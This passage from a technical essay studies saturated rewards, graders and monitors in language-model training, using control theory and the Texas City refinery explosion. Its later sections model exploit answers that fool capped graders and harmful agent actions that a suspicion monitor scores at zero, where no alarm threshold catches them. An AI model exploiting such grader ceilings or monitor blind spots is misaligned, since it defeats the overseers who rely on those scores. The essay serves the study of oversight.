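Answer length can also drift when the reward doesn't depend on it. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on correctness alone, and its average answer grew from 5,727 to 6,936 tokens. Much of the reasoning in its correct answers was still redundant or of little value. A correctness reward can't discourage this, because a padded solution and a concise one both earn 1.

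### Dropping groups and restoring contrast

The simplest remedy is to filter out prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, as in DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. The remaining batch is more informative, but generating the discarded answers still uses compute. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *COPO* that this waste is greatest for small models, which get every answer wrong on many prompts.

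Han and colleagues' alternative, COPO, compares prompts with each other. It standardizes each prompt's average reward across the batch and adds the result to the advantage of every answer to that prompt. This term has more weight when the answers agree. They report gains over GRPO on several mathematics benchmarks. However, when the policy always solves a prompt, COPO reinforces every sampled answer equally, which has the same effect as setting the baseline too low and can cause the random drift described earlier.

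Other methods are designed to create informative differences within the group. Liang and colleagues generate half of each group normally. For the other half, they start with ordinary text and then pick at random among the few most likely next tokens. This more exploratory half makes more mistakes on easy prompts. If all four normal answers and three of the four exploratory answers are right, the group has seven successes and one failure, so its advantages are no longer zero.

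With this method, Mixed-CUTS, Qwen3-4B reached 41.7 percent on AIME25, compared with 26.6 percent under GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter version gained less, rising from 22.8 to 28.1 percent. Liang and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two kinds of answer helps even when all of them are correct. Their variance formula doesn't support this, because equal rewards still give zero advantages.

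*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares remedies on a harder, fully saturated set, which contains only MATH problems on which the untrained model got all eight sampled answers right. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

| Training on saturated problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
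| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Rephrased prompts | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Mixed-CUTS | 30.91 | 36.79 |
| Added reward-model score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Added reward for diverse answers | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Two artificial zero rewards per group | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The screening was imperfect, which makes GRPO's gains on this set less surprising than they look. A model that solves a problem 95 percent of the time gets eight right answers in a row about two times in three, so some of these problems still produced occasional failures during training.

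Non-zero advantages do not guarantee that a model improves. Yang and colleagues added two artificial zero rewards to the calculation without adding any answers, which gave each of the eight correct answers an advantage of about +0.47. The larger model ended up worse than before training. The correct answers all received the same push because the baseline was again set too low, and drift is a plausible explanation for the damage. Using eight zeros instead of two roughly doubled the advantages and lowered the score slightly, to 32.36.

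Deliberately wrong answers worked best. Yang and colleagues told the model to write incorrect solutions. Each group contained two of these and six normal answers. When the researchers instead took a correct solution and changed only its final answer, the scores fell to 27.70 and 33.38, below GRPO for both models. Training on these altered solutions penalizes sound reasoning because the number at the end is wrong.

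The improvement over GRPO was 2.60 points for the smaller model and 2.48 for the larger one, though the larger model did slightly worse than with GRPO on AIME25. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain was only 0.66 points, while Mixed-CUTS fell 7.62 points below GRPO. Mixed-CUTS may depend on having some unsaturated problems in the training data, as Liang and colleagues did in their experiments.

Deliberate failures also helped when only 40 percent of the problems were saturated, raising the average from 37.97 to 39.78. In another run, Yang and colleagues kept checking for newly saturated problems and found 443 more by step 80, so developers would need to repeat the screening as the policy improves.

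### Shifting weight to unfinished objectives

If a system has several rewards, developers can reduce the influence of those that are nearly complete. Wang and colleagues first normalize each reward separately within the group, then multiply its advantage by:

w × (1 − saturation)^γ

Here w is the weight the developers chose. Saturation is the reward's average over the batch, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible reward and 1 is the highest. With γ = 0.75, a correctness reward averaging 0.5 keeps 59 percent of its weight, while a length reward averaging 0.92 keeps 15 percent. If the two started with equal weights, correctness now counts about four times as much as length.

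In the experiment where GRPO reduced accuracy to 33.2 percent, this method reached 49.9 percent with answers averaging 856 tokens. It kept most of the reduction in length without losing accuracy. A method that normalized the rewards separately but kept fixed weights reached 42.6 percent. The best competing adaptive method reached 47.4 percent at almost the same length, and the 2.5-point gap is similar in size to the variation between training seeds.

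Weighting each reward by its remaining room for improvement puts less pressure on an objective that is nearly finished. In 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, this method was more accurate than fixed weights in 12, but more of its answers exceeded the length budget in 10 of the 15. The formula also assumes that every reward can reach its stated maximum. If errors in a reward keep its average at 0.6, the method counts the remaining 0.4 as room for improvement and keeps giving that reward a large weight. With only one reward, reweighting changes nothing because there is no other objective to shift the weight to.

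### Replacing the scale

A reward that has become too easy to earn can also be made more demanding. *SCOPE-RL* does this in two stages. The first gives partial credit for intermediate questions on hard problems. The second scores the reasoning in correct answers, using a judge model to label each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. Wrong answers get zero, so a policy can't gain from neat reasoning alone.

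Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first stage. After training on one dataset, accuracy was 55.80 percent with GRPO, 65.86 percent after the first stage and 66.35 percent after the second. The second stage mainly shortened answers, from an average of 6,948 tokens to 5,815. On another dataset, the second stage added 2.43 points of accuracy and saved fewer tokens. Once a policy gets the answer right, a finer score for its reasoning seems to improve efficiency more reliably than correctness.

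Chen and colleagues rewrite the rubric during training. One model alternates between answering prompts and writing rubrics, while a separate judge model stays fixed. Their system, RACE, sorts each group of answers as it arrives:

- If the scores differ enough, the group trains the policy.
- If the scores are nearly equal and the answers are also alike in wording and meaning, the system leaves the group out.
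- If the scores are nearly equal but the answers differ, the system blames the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

When enough groups have high and nearly equal scores, the system switches from training the policy to training the rubric writer on saved pairs of answers. A new rubric gets more reward for a larger gap between the two answers' scores, provided it ranks them in the same order as the old rubric. The reward reaches its maximum when the gap matches the old rubric's gap, or 0.05 if the old gap was smaller than that. Some of the old rankings are probably noise, because they come from a rubric that had just failed to separate the answers clearly.

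RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for a method that switched between policy and rubric training on a fixed schedule. Its rubrics also matched known preferences somewhat better, scoring 49.2 on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0 for the fixed-schedule method. A conventional reward model scored 86.4 there but produced the weakest policy, averaging 63.5. This fits Razin and colleagues' argument that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model good for training, although over-optimization could also explain it.

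Rewriting the rubric didn't eliminate saturation. The share of uniform groups was 24.2 percent at step 50 and 22.4 percent at step 700, and the average standard deviation within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064. Under the fixed schedule, the share rose from 29 percent at step 800 to 44 percent at step 1,000. Chen and colleagues measured this increase on a separate set of 100 prompts, so the two trends are not directly comparable.

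RACE also uses a control loop to adjust its threshold for "nearly equal", aiming to set aside about 20 percent of groups. The loop is an integrator because each adjustment adds to the previous threshold, although Chen and colleagues call it a proportional controller. If 24.5 percent of groups are exactly uniform, no threshold can bring the share down to 20 percent, and the error persists, which is a known cause of integrator windup. By the published formula, the threshold should then drift down to zero, where a built-in limit clamps it and prevents windup.

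### Mastery or a coarse reward

A uniform group can mean that the policy has mastered a prompt, or that the reward is too coarse to register differences that matter. In their programming experiments, for example, Wang and colleagues gave a coarse reward for programs that ran without errors and another reward for the share of tests passed. On Codeforces problems, a policy trained with fixed weights wrote programs that ran without errors 91.4 percent of the time, so it would have looked almost fully trained by the first reward alone, but its programs passed only 10.6 percent of the tests.

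Developers can start by recording the share of uniform groups and the mean reward. A high share with a low mean reward indicates that the prompts are too hard or the checker is broken. When the reward is stuck at zero, the troubleshooting guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends first checking the variance within groups, the code that extracts the answer, and the format reward. Razin and colleagues (2023) also found many prompts with low variance and poor rewards in three of seven datasets. Reinforcement learning hardly improved the rewards on these prompts, but a short period of supervised training beforehand made it much more effective. On some datasets, supervised training on 1 percent of the prompts was enough to reach 96 percent of the reward obtained by using all of them.

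If the mean score is high, the next step is to check how much the answers differ, as in RACE. But variety among answers doesn't prove that the reward is too coarse. The Wimbledon question discussed earlier has several equally correct answers, and RACE's rule would treat their equal scores as a failure of the rubric. Training a new rubric to separate them would make the reward oversensitive. Similar answers are ambiguous too, because the policy may have mastered the prompt or may have settled on one adequate response and stopped exploring others.

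The deciding test is a finer measurement not used in training, such as stricter unit tests, a stronger judge or a careful human comparison.

| Pattern in the training log | Possible explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups, low mean reward | Prompts too hard, or a faulty checker | Read the answers and test the checker on known solutions |
| Uniform groups, high mean, similar answers | Mastery, or a policy stuck on one response | Sample more answers and try harder versions of the prompt |
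| Uniform groups, high mean, different answers | A coarse reward, or several equally good answers | Compare the same answers with a finer measure |
| Tiny differences near the maximum | Small real differences, or noise | Score the same answers again under slightly changed conditions |

If some answers consistently score higher than others on the finer measure, the reward was too coarse and the policy still has something to learn. If the answers score the same and meet the developers' standard, the developers can retire the prompt, provided they have sampled enough answers. A policy that fails 5 percent of the time will often produce eight correct answers in a row, and ruling out a failure rate that high at the usual 95 percent confidence level takes 59 consecutive successes.

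## What a saturated reward model or monitor cannot see

Sometimes a developer or a controller has only a saturated reading to work with. Control engineers have worked out how much a controller can still do with that reading alone.

### Steering by the sign

A thermometer stuck at the top of its scale gives only a lower limit for the temperature, but it still shows that the temperature is above the range, which can be enough to bring a process back into range.

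Take the unstable process from the discussion of anti-windup, which multiplies its own deviation by 1.5 at each step. This time the actuator has no limit, but the sensor stops at −1 and 1:

x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k)

y(k) = sat(x(k))

The controller has the first formula but not the starting deviation, which is 5. It pushes downwards, doubling the force each time, until the reading changes sign. It then calculates the interval that must contain x and applies the push that would move the middle of that interval to zero.

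| Step | True deviation x | Reading y | What the controller can infer | Next command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | At least 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | At least 1 | −4 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 1 | At least 1 | −8 |
| 3 | −1.63 | −1 | Between −6.5 and −1 | +5.63 |
| 4 | 3.19 | 1 | Between 1 and 4.13 | −3.84 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | −1.41 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between steps 2 and 3, the deviation jumps from above the sensor's range to below it, but the controller can still bound it from both sides. The deviation was at least 1 before the push of −8, so afterwards it is at least 1.5 − 8 = −6.5, and the new reading shows that it is at most −1. Each later saturated reading rules out at least half of the possible values, and the process stretches the remaining interval by a factor of 1.5. The interval therefore shrinks until a reading falls inside the sensor's range. If the process multiplied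 the deviation by more than 2, the interval could grow faster than the readings reduce it.

In 1996 Kreisselmeier proved a much more general result, which Hilhorst (2011) explains in detail in *Stabilisation of Linear Time-Invariant Systems subject to Output Saturation*. It covers every linear process with one input and one output, however unstable, if the input can steer the whole internal state and unsaturated readings would reveal that state. The controller divides time into intervals of length T. If the reading stays at its limit for a whole interval, the controller pushes the output away from that limit, and the push grows by a factor of exp(2T‖A‖) per interval. The norm ‖A‖ limits how fast the process can grow by itself, so the push eventually outgrows it. Once the output enters the sensor's range, even for an instant, the controller computes the full state and brings it to zero within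 the next interval.

The proof requires a perfect model, an unlimited actuator and continuous, noise-free readings. If the controller reads the sensor only at set moments, a violent push can carry the output through the whole range between two readings. Hilhorst simulated this with 10,000 readings per interval, and the output still diverged. The controller also magnifies noise, because it has to reconstruct the state from a very short stretch of data. For processes that don't grow by themselves, Hilhorst designed gentler controllers that work with periodic readings and tolerate some noise.

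Lin and Hu (2001) showed in *Semi-global stabilization of linear systems subject to output saturation* that a simpler, linear controller can also work. Their guarantee is semi-global, meaning that the designer can cover any bounded set of starting states but must choose it in advance. It also requires the zeros of the process to lie in the closed left half of the complex plane. Roughly, a zero describes internal motion that leaves the output at zero, and the condition excludes hidden motion that grows exponentially. An earlier version (2000) presents this as the mirror image of a known result for saturated actuators, which restricts how the process moves by itself instead of its hidden motion.

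When several sensors are saturated, the controller in *Stabilization of Multiple-Input Multiple-Output Linear Systems With Saturated Outputs* brings their outputs back into range one at a time. The method in *An efficient approach to stabilization for linear systems subject to output saturation* (Xie and Liu, 2023) can bring several back at the same time.

### Anti-windup without the true value

For a saturated sensor, the equivalent of back-calculation would use the difference between the true output and the reading. Sofrony and Turner point out in *Coprime factor anti-windup for systems with sensor saturation* that the true output is unknown, which is why the system has a sensor. The controller therefore needs an estimate. Engineers have not agreed on a standard design, so *Anti-windup compensation for systems with sensor saturation* (Turner and Tarbouriech, 2009) compares several candidates.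 It also gives conditions under which a suitable compensator for global stability exists.

Sofrony and Turner borrow a method from fault detection. A model predicts the sensor's reading, and the controller uses the gap between the predicted and actual readings to correct itself. Their analysis assumes a perfect model, so the gap is zero while the sensor is in range. With a real plant, the gap never quite disappears, so the correction is always slightly active.

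If the process is stable by itself, one choice of parameters in Sofrony and Turner's analysis guarantees the loop's stability unconditionally. But that choice essentially disconnects the sensor from the controller, so the loop makes almost no use of its measurements. Sofrony and Turner advise against it.

These results are of limited help with capped rewards. The controllers bring the output back into range because their target lies there. In training, the target is the top of the scale, so nothing pushes the optimizer back to the range where the score would vary again. Unlike a saturated gauge, a reward of 1 also doesn't show the direction of the error.

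### The overfilled tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after maintenance. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reports 15 deaths and 180 injuries in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the readings with the actual levels.

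| Time | Reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of filling, night shift | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The level reading fell while the tower filled. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2007) explains why in a safety bulletin. The instrument measured the force on a displacer, a solid body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covered the displacer completely, the force depended on the liquid's density and no longer on its level. The furnace was heating the liquid, so its density fell and the reading fell with it.

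This was worse than ordinary saturation. A gauge stuck at 100 percent would have been consistent with a rising level, but this one showed the level falling. Kreisselmeier's controller would also have failed with this gauge, because it assumes that a reading stays at its limit while the true value is beyond it.

The alarms didn't make up for the gauge. One went off at 3:09 a.m., when the level reached 7.6 feet, and stayed on until the explosion at 1:20 p.m. An alarm has only two states, so this one gave the same signal at 8 feet and at 158 feet. A second, independent switch should have triggered an alarm at 7.9 feet but never did. The startup procedure called for a reading of 50 percent, but operators routinely filled the tower well beyond that because the level tended to drop during startup, so they were used to high readings.

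Comparing the flows in and out could have exposed the problem, but the flow meter was wrong too. Feed was entering the tower and little or nothing was leaving, yet the meter showed 4,300 barrels a day going out. Operations staff had reported the level transmitter as inaccurate before the startup, but supervisors postponed the repair. The gauge was one cause among many, and the CSB also describes a poor shift handover, missing supervision and skipped safety checks.

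The Texas City gauge responded to a different quantity outside the conditions it was built for. A reward model that scores answers unlike its training data may similarly respond mainly to length or tone, and its scores can still look normal.

### Averages of capped scores

Statisticians call a measurement censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. Treating the limit as the true value makes differences look smaller than they are.

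Suppose the true quality of each model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Model A's true average is at the score's ceiling, and Model B's is 1 point above it. Half of A's answers and 84 percent of B's get the top score. The recorded average is 0.40 points below the ceiling for A and 0.08 points below it for B, so a true gap of 1 point is recorded as 0.32.

An analyst who knows the shape and spread of the curves can recover the true gap from the share of answers at the ceiling. But the analyst can't use the recorded scores to check the curves' shape above the ceiling. The scores could be exactly the same if B's best answers were much better than a bell curve predicts, or if some of them were exploits that deserve no credit.

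### Choosing among top scorers

The effect of a ceiling is easiest to calculate for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers, a grader scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are good, 2 percent are exploits that fool the grader, and 78 percent are poor.

A capped grader gives its maximum to half of the good answers and to all of the exploits. The plateau then holds 12 percent of all answers, and one in six of those is an exploit. If the system breaks ties at random, it returns an exploit with probability:

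(1 − 0.88^N)/6

This never exceeds one sixth, however many answers the model writes. An uncapped grader that ranks the exploits above everything else selects an exploit whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. The table assumes both graders rank the other good answers above the poor ones.

| Answers sampled | Exploit chosen, capped | Exploit chosen, uncapped | Good answer chosen, capped | Good answer chosen, uncapped |
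|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 12% | 18% | 80% | 73% |
| 100 | 17% | 87% | 83% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 17% | Nearly 100% | 83% | Nearly 0% |

The ceiling prevents most of the harm but makes the remaining harm harder to find. With the uncapped grader, a developer who reads the highest-scoring answer in a large batch finds an exploit immediately. With the capped grader, exploits tie with good answers for the top score, so the developer has to read 17 randomly chosen top scorers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one exploit.

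The protection also depends on what else gets the maximum score. On a harder task, perhaps only 1 percent of answers are good and 2 percent are still exploits. If half the good answers again get the maximum score, four out of five top scorers are exploits. When the sample is large, nearly all the selected answers have the maximum score in both cases, so you can't tell from the score which case applies.

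In theory, training with a KL penalty gives the same ratio. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's weight. Answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so exploits stay at one sixth of the plateau however weak the penalty is.

Actual training may not preserve the ratio. In a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, the average push on an answer is proportional to its probability. Suppose the exploit is a single stock answer with a probability of 2 percent, while the good answers on the plateau come in 100 wordings with a probability of 0.1 percent each. The exploit then gets 20 times the push of each good wording, and its share of the plateau's probability grows.

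### Errors among the best answers

The uncapped grader in this example ranks 98 percent of the answers correctly relative to one another but still fails, because its errors are at the top of the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors there are the main cause of over-optimization.

In their theory, u is an answer's score from the reward model and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of answers with that score. Both are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting model. The best policy for a KL penalty of weight β then has an expected win rate against the starting model of:

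∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The factor e^(u/β) gives high scores far more weight than low ones. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of the scores gets 63 percent of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1 percent. The KL divergence depends only on β, so we can compare reward models with different errors at the same distance from the starting model. The table applies the formula to a perfect reward model, one that reverses the order of the worst half of answers, and one that reverses the order of the best half.

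| Penalty weight β | Correct ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.2 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 51.0% |

A reward model's errors among poor answers hardly matter once optimization is strong, but errors among good answers produce the typical pattern of over-optimization, in which the win rate rises, peaks and then falls. Zhang and colleagues also find that a reward model can misgrade most answers and still approach the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence if it ranks the top 10 percent correctly.

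The theory assumes that the score depends only on an answer's true quality, so it doesn't cover oversensitivity, where equally good answers get different scores. It also assumes that there are no ties, but the effect of a ceiling can be derived from the same optimal policy. If the best half of all answers share the maximum reward, a policy with a very weak penalty produces only answers from that half, in their original proportions, and its win rate approaches 75 percent. If the reward model ranked that half correctly, the win rate would approach 100 percent, and if it reversed their order, 50 percent. In general, a ceiling over the best share c of answers limits the win rate to 1 − c/2, whereas reversing their order lowers it to 1 − c. A ceiling over the best tenth therefore lowers the win rate by at most 5 points, and it is better than no ceiling if the reward model's ranking above that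 level is worse than random.

### Rubrics for telling great answers apart

Sigmoid rewards flatten the top of the scale because the reward model isn't reliable there. Zhang and colleagues instead try to improve the measurement in that region. They score answers with a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. The maximum is 1, and two answers that satisfy the same criteria get the same reward even if one is clearly better.

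To break such ties, they start with a pool of strong answers from other models. A language model scores the pool with the current rubric, takes the two highest-scoring answers and writes new criteria that distinguish them. It then repeats the process with the revised rubric. In one medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The revised rubric required answers to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two did.

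They tested the method by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and comparing the results with Qwen3-8B, a stronger finished version of the same model. The "good" answers came from a weaker Gemini model, the "great" answers from a stronger one, and the diverse set from a wider range of strong models. The table gives win rates.

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
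| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Supervised training on the great answers reached 35.9 percent on the general prompts, better than reinforcement learning with the unrefined rubric. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria from experts, the score rose from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the last. In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubric peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

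Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each rubric agreed with the judge about which of two answers was better. Refinement raised agreement from 66.2 to 69.8 percent for pairs of weak answers, and from 40.3 to 47.9 percent for pairs of strong answers. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50 percent doesn't mean that the rubric was worse than guessing. It does show that even a refined rubric had little ability to tell strong answers apart.

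These accuracy figures don't fully explain the training results. Four great pairs without extra diversity gave slightly higher agreement on strong answers, 49.2 percent, but slightly worse policies. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that a mismatch between two judges' preferences couldn't distort the comparison, but it means the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1. A criterion that separates two great answers could reflect GPT-4.1's taste as easily as a real difference in quality. If it reflects taste, the reward would be oversensitive.

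### How far selection reaches into the tail

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out how much of the top of the scale best-of-N selection uses. If u is an answer's rank among all possible answers to a prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality at that rank, the expected quality of the selected answer is:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

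With 64 samples, the chosen answer comes from the top 1 percent of scores about half the time. The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves their order, including a sigmoid, leaves the result unchanged. A hard ceiling changes the result because it creates ties among the top scores, which replace the top of the curve with its average. In the selection example, answers in the top 2 percent of uncapped scores have a quality of zero, so the chance of a good answer peaks at 74 percent with 11 samples and then falls. Under the ceiling, Q is 5/6 across the plateau, and the chance of a good answer never falls far.

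Gui and colleagues prove that quality can fall as N grows only if Q turns downwards somewhere. They then ask which kinds of error bend it. For a score equal to the true quality plus an independent error, with true quality bounded, there are three cases:

- With errors that follow a bell curve, quality keeps rising towards the best possible.
- With errors whose tails shrink exponentially (a Laplace distribution), quality rises and then levels off. If 20 percent of answers are correct, correctness adds 1 point to the score and the errors have a scale of 1, the system returns a correct answer at most 40 percent of the time.
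- With heavier tails, extreme scores say almost nothing about quality, and the result falls back to that of a random answer.

The first case assumes that errors have the same spread for all answers. If errors vary most for poor answers, even bell-curve errors can make the result worse than random selection. In one of the simulations where this kind of error caused a decline, the grader still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

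A test with too few samples can't rule out such a decline. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a defect in the top 0.1 percent of scores can change the expected quality by at most 1 percentage point when N is 10, but by up to 63 points when N is 1,000. Developers who increase the number of samples therefore rely on a part of the scale that their earlier tests hardly covered.

Real reward models did better than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt and known correctness. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, the eighth of answers that the reward model ranked highest was worse than average, and all six were on the one code-writing task. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three other models, accuracy was below the single-sample level from two samples onwards, and 7.6 to 17.1 points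 below it at 32.

Limiting the number of samples helped where the tail was bad. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a limit and the other half to test it. The limit gained an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.85 points over all 65. A softer rule, which doesn't always choose the highest-ranked answer, did almost as well.

The measure of tail quality predicted where a limit would help, but the reward model's ordinary accuracy did so about equally well. The spread of the scores alone did worse than guessing. Finding a bad tail therefore requires answers whose true quality someone has checked.

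### Floors, ceilings and alarm thresholds

A monitor's score can saturate at either end of its scale, with different consequences. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor rates how suspicious each action is from 0 to 100, and human reviewers have time to check 100 of the actions.

| Monitor's score | Actions | Harmful actions | Harmful actions found by checking 100 at random |
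|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 6 | 1.2 a day |
| 1 to 99 | 500 | 1 | 0.2 a day |
| 0 | 9,000 | 3 | One every 30 days |

When 500 actions all get the monitor's maximum score, reviewers know to worry about them but not which to check first, so a disastrous action may wait behind hundreds of trivial ones. A second monitor that ranks only these 500 could help, as could more reviewers.

The floor is harder to deal with because nothing prompts anyone to look there. Moving the alarm threshold doesn't help, because any threshold from 1 to 100 flags all of the 500 top-rated actions and none of the 9,000 lowest-rated ones. It only changes which of the 500 in between are flagged. To find the three harmful actions at the floor, the developers need random checks or a monitor that uses different evidence.

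Random checks also help estimate how much harm the monitor misses. If reviewers check 300 of the zero-rated actions and find nothing harmful, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of those actions are harmful. In this example, that could still mean up to 90 harmful actions a day. A small audit can therefore rule out a badly broken monitor, but not rare harm.

A threshold discards more information by reducing the score to an alarm that is either on or off. If developers record only whether each day had an alarm, a day with one suspicious action looks the same as a day with 400. If harmless work sets off the alarm every day, the alarm is effectively saturated, as it was at Texas City. Developers can keep the underlying scores and the number of alarms, which still vary when the daily record no longer does.

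If a monitor's score adjusts the weight of a penalty in training, a reading stuck above its target can also cause windup. More generally, training a policy against a monitor can make the monitor's readings less informative, because a lower score may no longer mean better behaviour.

### Safety tests that models nearly always pass

Safety evaluations often report the share of test prompts on which a model behaved acceptably. As that share approaches 100 percent, the test loses its ability to distinguish between models. The table shows what a 200-prompt test would reveal about three models with different failure rates, assuming that failures are independent and the test resembles real use.

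| True failure rate | Chance of a perfect score | Failures per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 100 |

The second and third models will usually both get perfect scores, although one fails ten times as often as the other. The test will probably not show a similar decline between a developer's old version and its new one. A test needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of catching even one failure from a model that fails on 0.1 percent of prompts.

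Adding more prompts of the same kind only helps detect rare failures on that kind of prompt. If the model fails mainly in long tasks or unusual situations and the test contains only short, obvious requests, a perfect score on a million prompts would not rule out those failures. Harder prompts make the score vary again. So does a graded score that distinguishes a clear success from a near miss, if the grader can reliably tell them apart.

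A perfect score has the opposite meaning on a test of dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws. Developers can use a low score to argue that a model is too weak to do serious damage, provided the model was trying and had suitable tools. Once a model answers every question correctly, the test shows only that it can solve the hardest question, and its ability may be far beyond that. A more capable successor will get the same score, so the developers need either a harder test or an argument for safety that doesn't depend on the model being weak.

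## Internal values that keep growing during training

Some learners keep receiving an error after a limit has cut off its effect. This can cause windup, in which an internal value keeps growing after it has stopped being useful. A flat reward alone doesn't cause windup.

### Actions beyond the limit

A policy for a robot or vehicle usually outputs numbers, such as a torque or a steering angle. During training, it often draws each number from a bell curve whose mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the network. Because the bell curve is unbounded, a draw can fall outside the machine's permitted range, and the software then clips it to the nearest limit. With an upper limit of 1, draws of 1.1 and 3 both become 1.

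Suppose that larger actions are always better, so that the reward is simply the clipped action. Ignoring the lower limit, the average reward J changes with the mean at the rate:

dJ/dμ = P(a < 1)

Suppose a value is drawn from a distribution and then clipped at a limit of 1. Draws below the limit earn less reward than draws above it, so raising the distribution's mean always increases the expected reward slightly, even when the mean is already above 1. The mean therefore keeps rising during training, but more and more slowly.

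| Distance of the mean above the limit | Share of draws inside the range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1σ | 16% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.13% |
| 4σ | 0.003% |

The drift does damage when a smaller action becomes the better choice. When the mean is 3σ above the limit, a batch of 1,000 draws contains about one action inside the range. All the others have the same effect on the machine, so the batch provides almost no information about whether a smaller action would get a higher reward. If the reward in this example reverses, the slope keeps its size and changes sign, so the mean takes as long to return to the limit as it took to drift away.

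Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, call this "action windup". They point out that passing each draw through the tanh function, a common alternative to clipping, doesn't prevent it. Tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, so the output stays in range, but the input can still grow without bound. Tanh(3) is already 0.995, and raising the input from 3 to 10 adds less than 0.005 to the output.

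### A penalty on the mean

Williams and colleagues add a term to the training loss. With actions scaled so that the limits are −1 and 1, it is:

c × max(|μ| − 0.9, 0)²

The term is zero while the mean is within 0.9 of the centre, and outside that range it pulls the mean back. Classical back-calculation similarly has no effect on a controller until its command passes the limit. The algorithm doubles the coefficient c when the average squared excess is more than 1.5 times a target of 0.01, and halves c when it is less than the target divided by 1.5. A mean exactly at the limit exceeds 0.9 by 0.1, whose square is 0.01, so the target lets a policy reach the limit without going far beyond it.

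The coefficient c can wind up too. If the means stay well inside the range for 20 updates, c halves 20 times and falls to about a millionth of its starting value. It then needs 20 doublings to recover, and the means can drift during that time. The published algorithm sets no minimum for c, though adding one would be easy.

The test was a simulated space shuttle re-entry. The policy had to glide the shuttle to the highest latitude it could reach without overheating, and arrive at a set altitude, speed and descent angle. The policy set the shape of each manoeuvre and its duration, from 2 to 30 seconds.

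| Policy | Latitude reached from the standard start | Average return over 1,000 varied starts | Missed the final conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the anti-windup term | 29.96° | 34.67 | 0 |
| Without it | 24.72° | 28.65 | 7 |
| With it, but manoeuvres fixed at 4 seconds | 27.96° | 28.94 | 955 |

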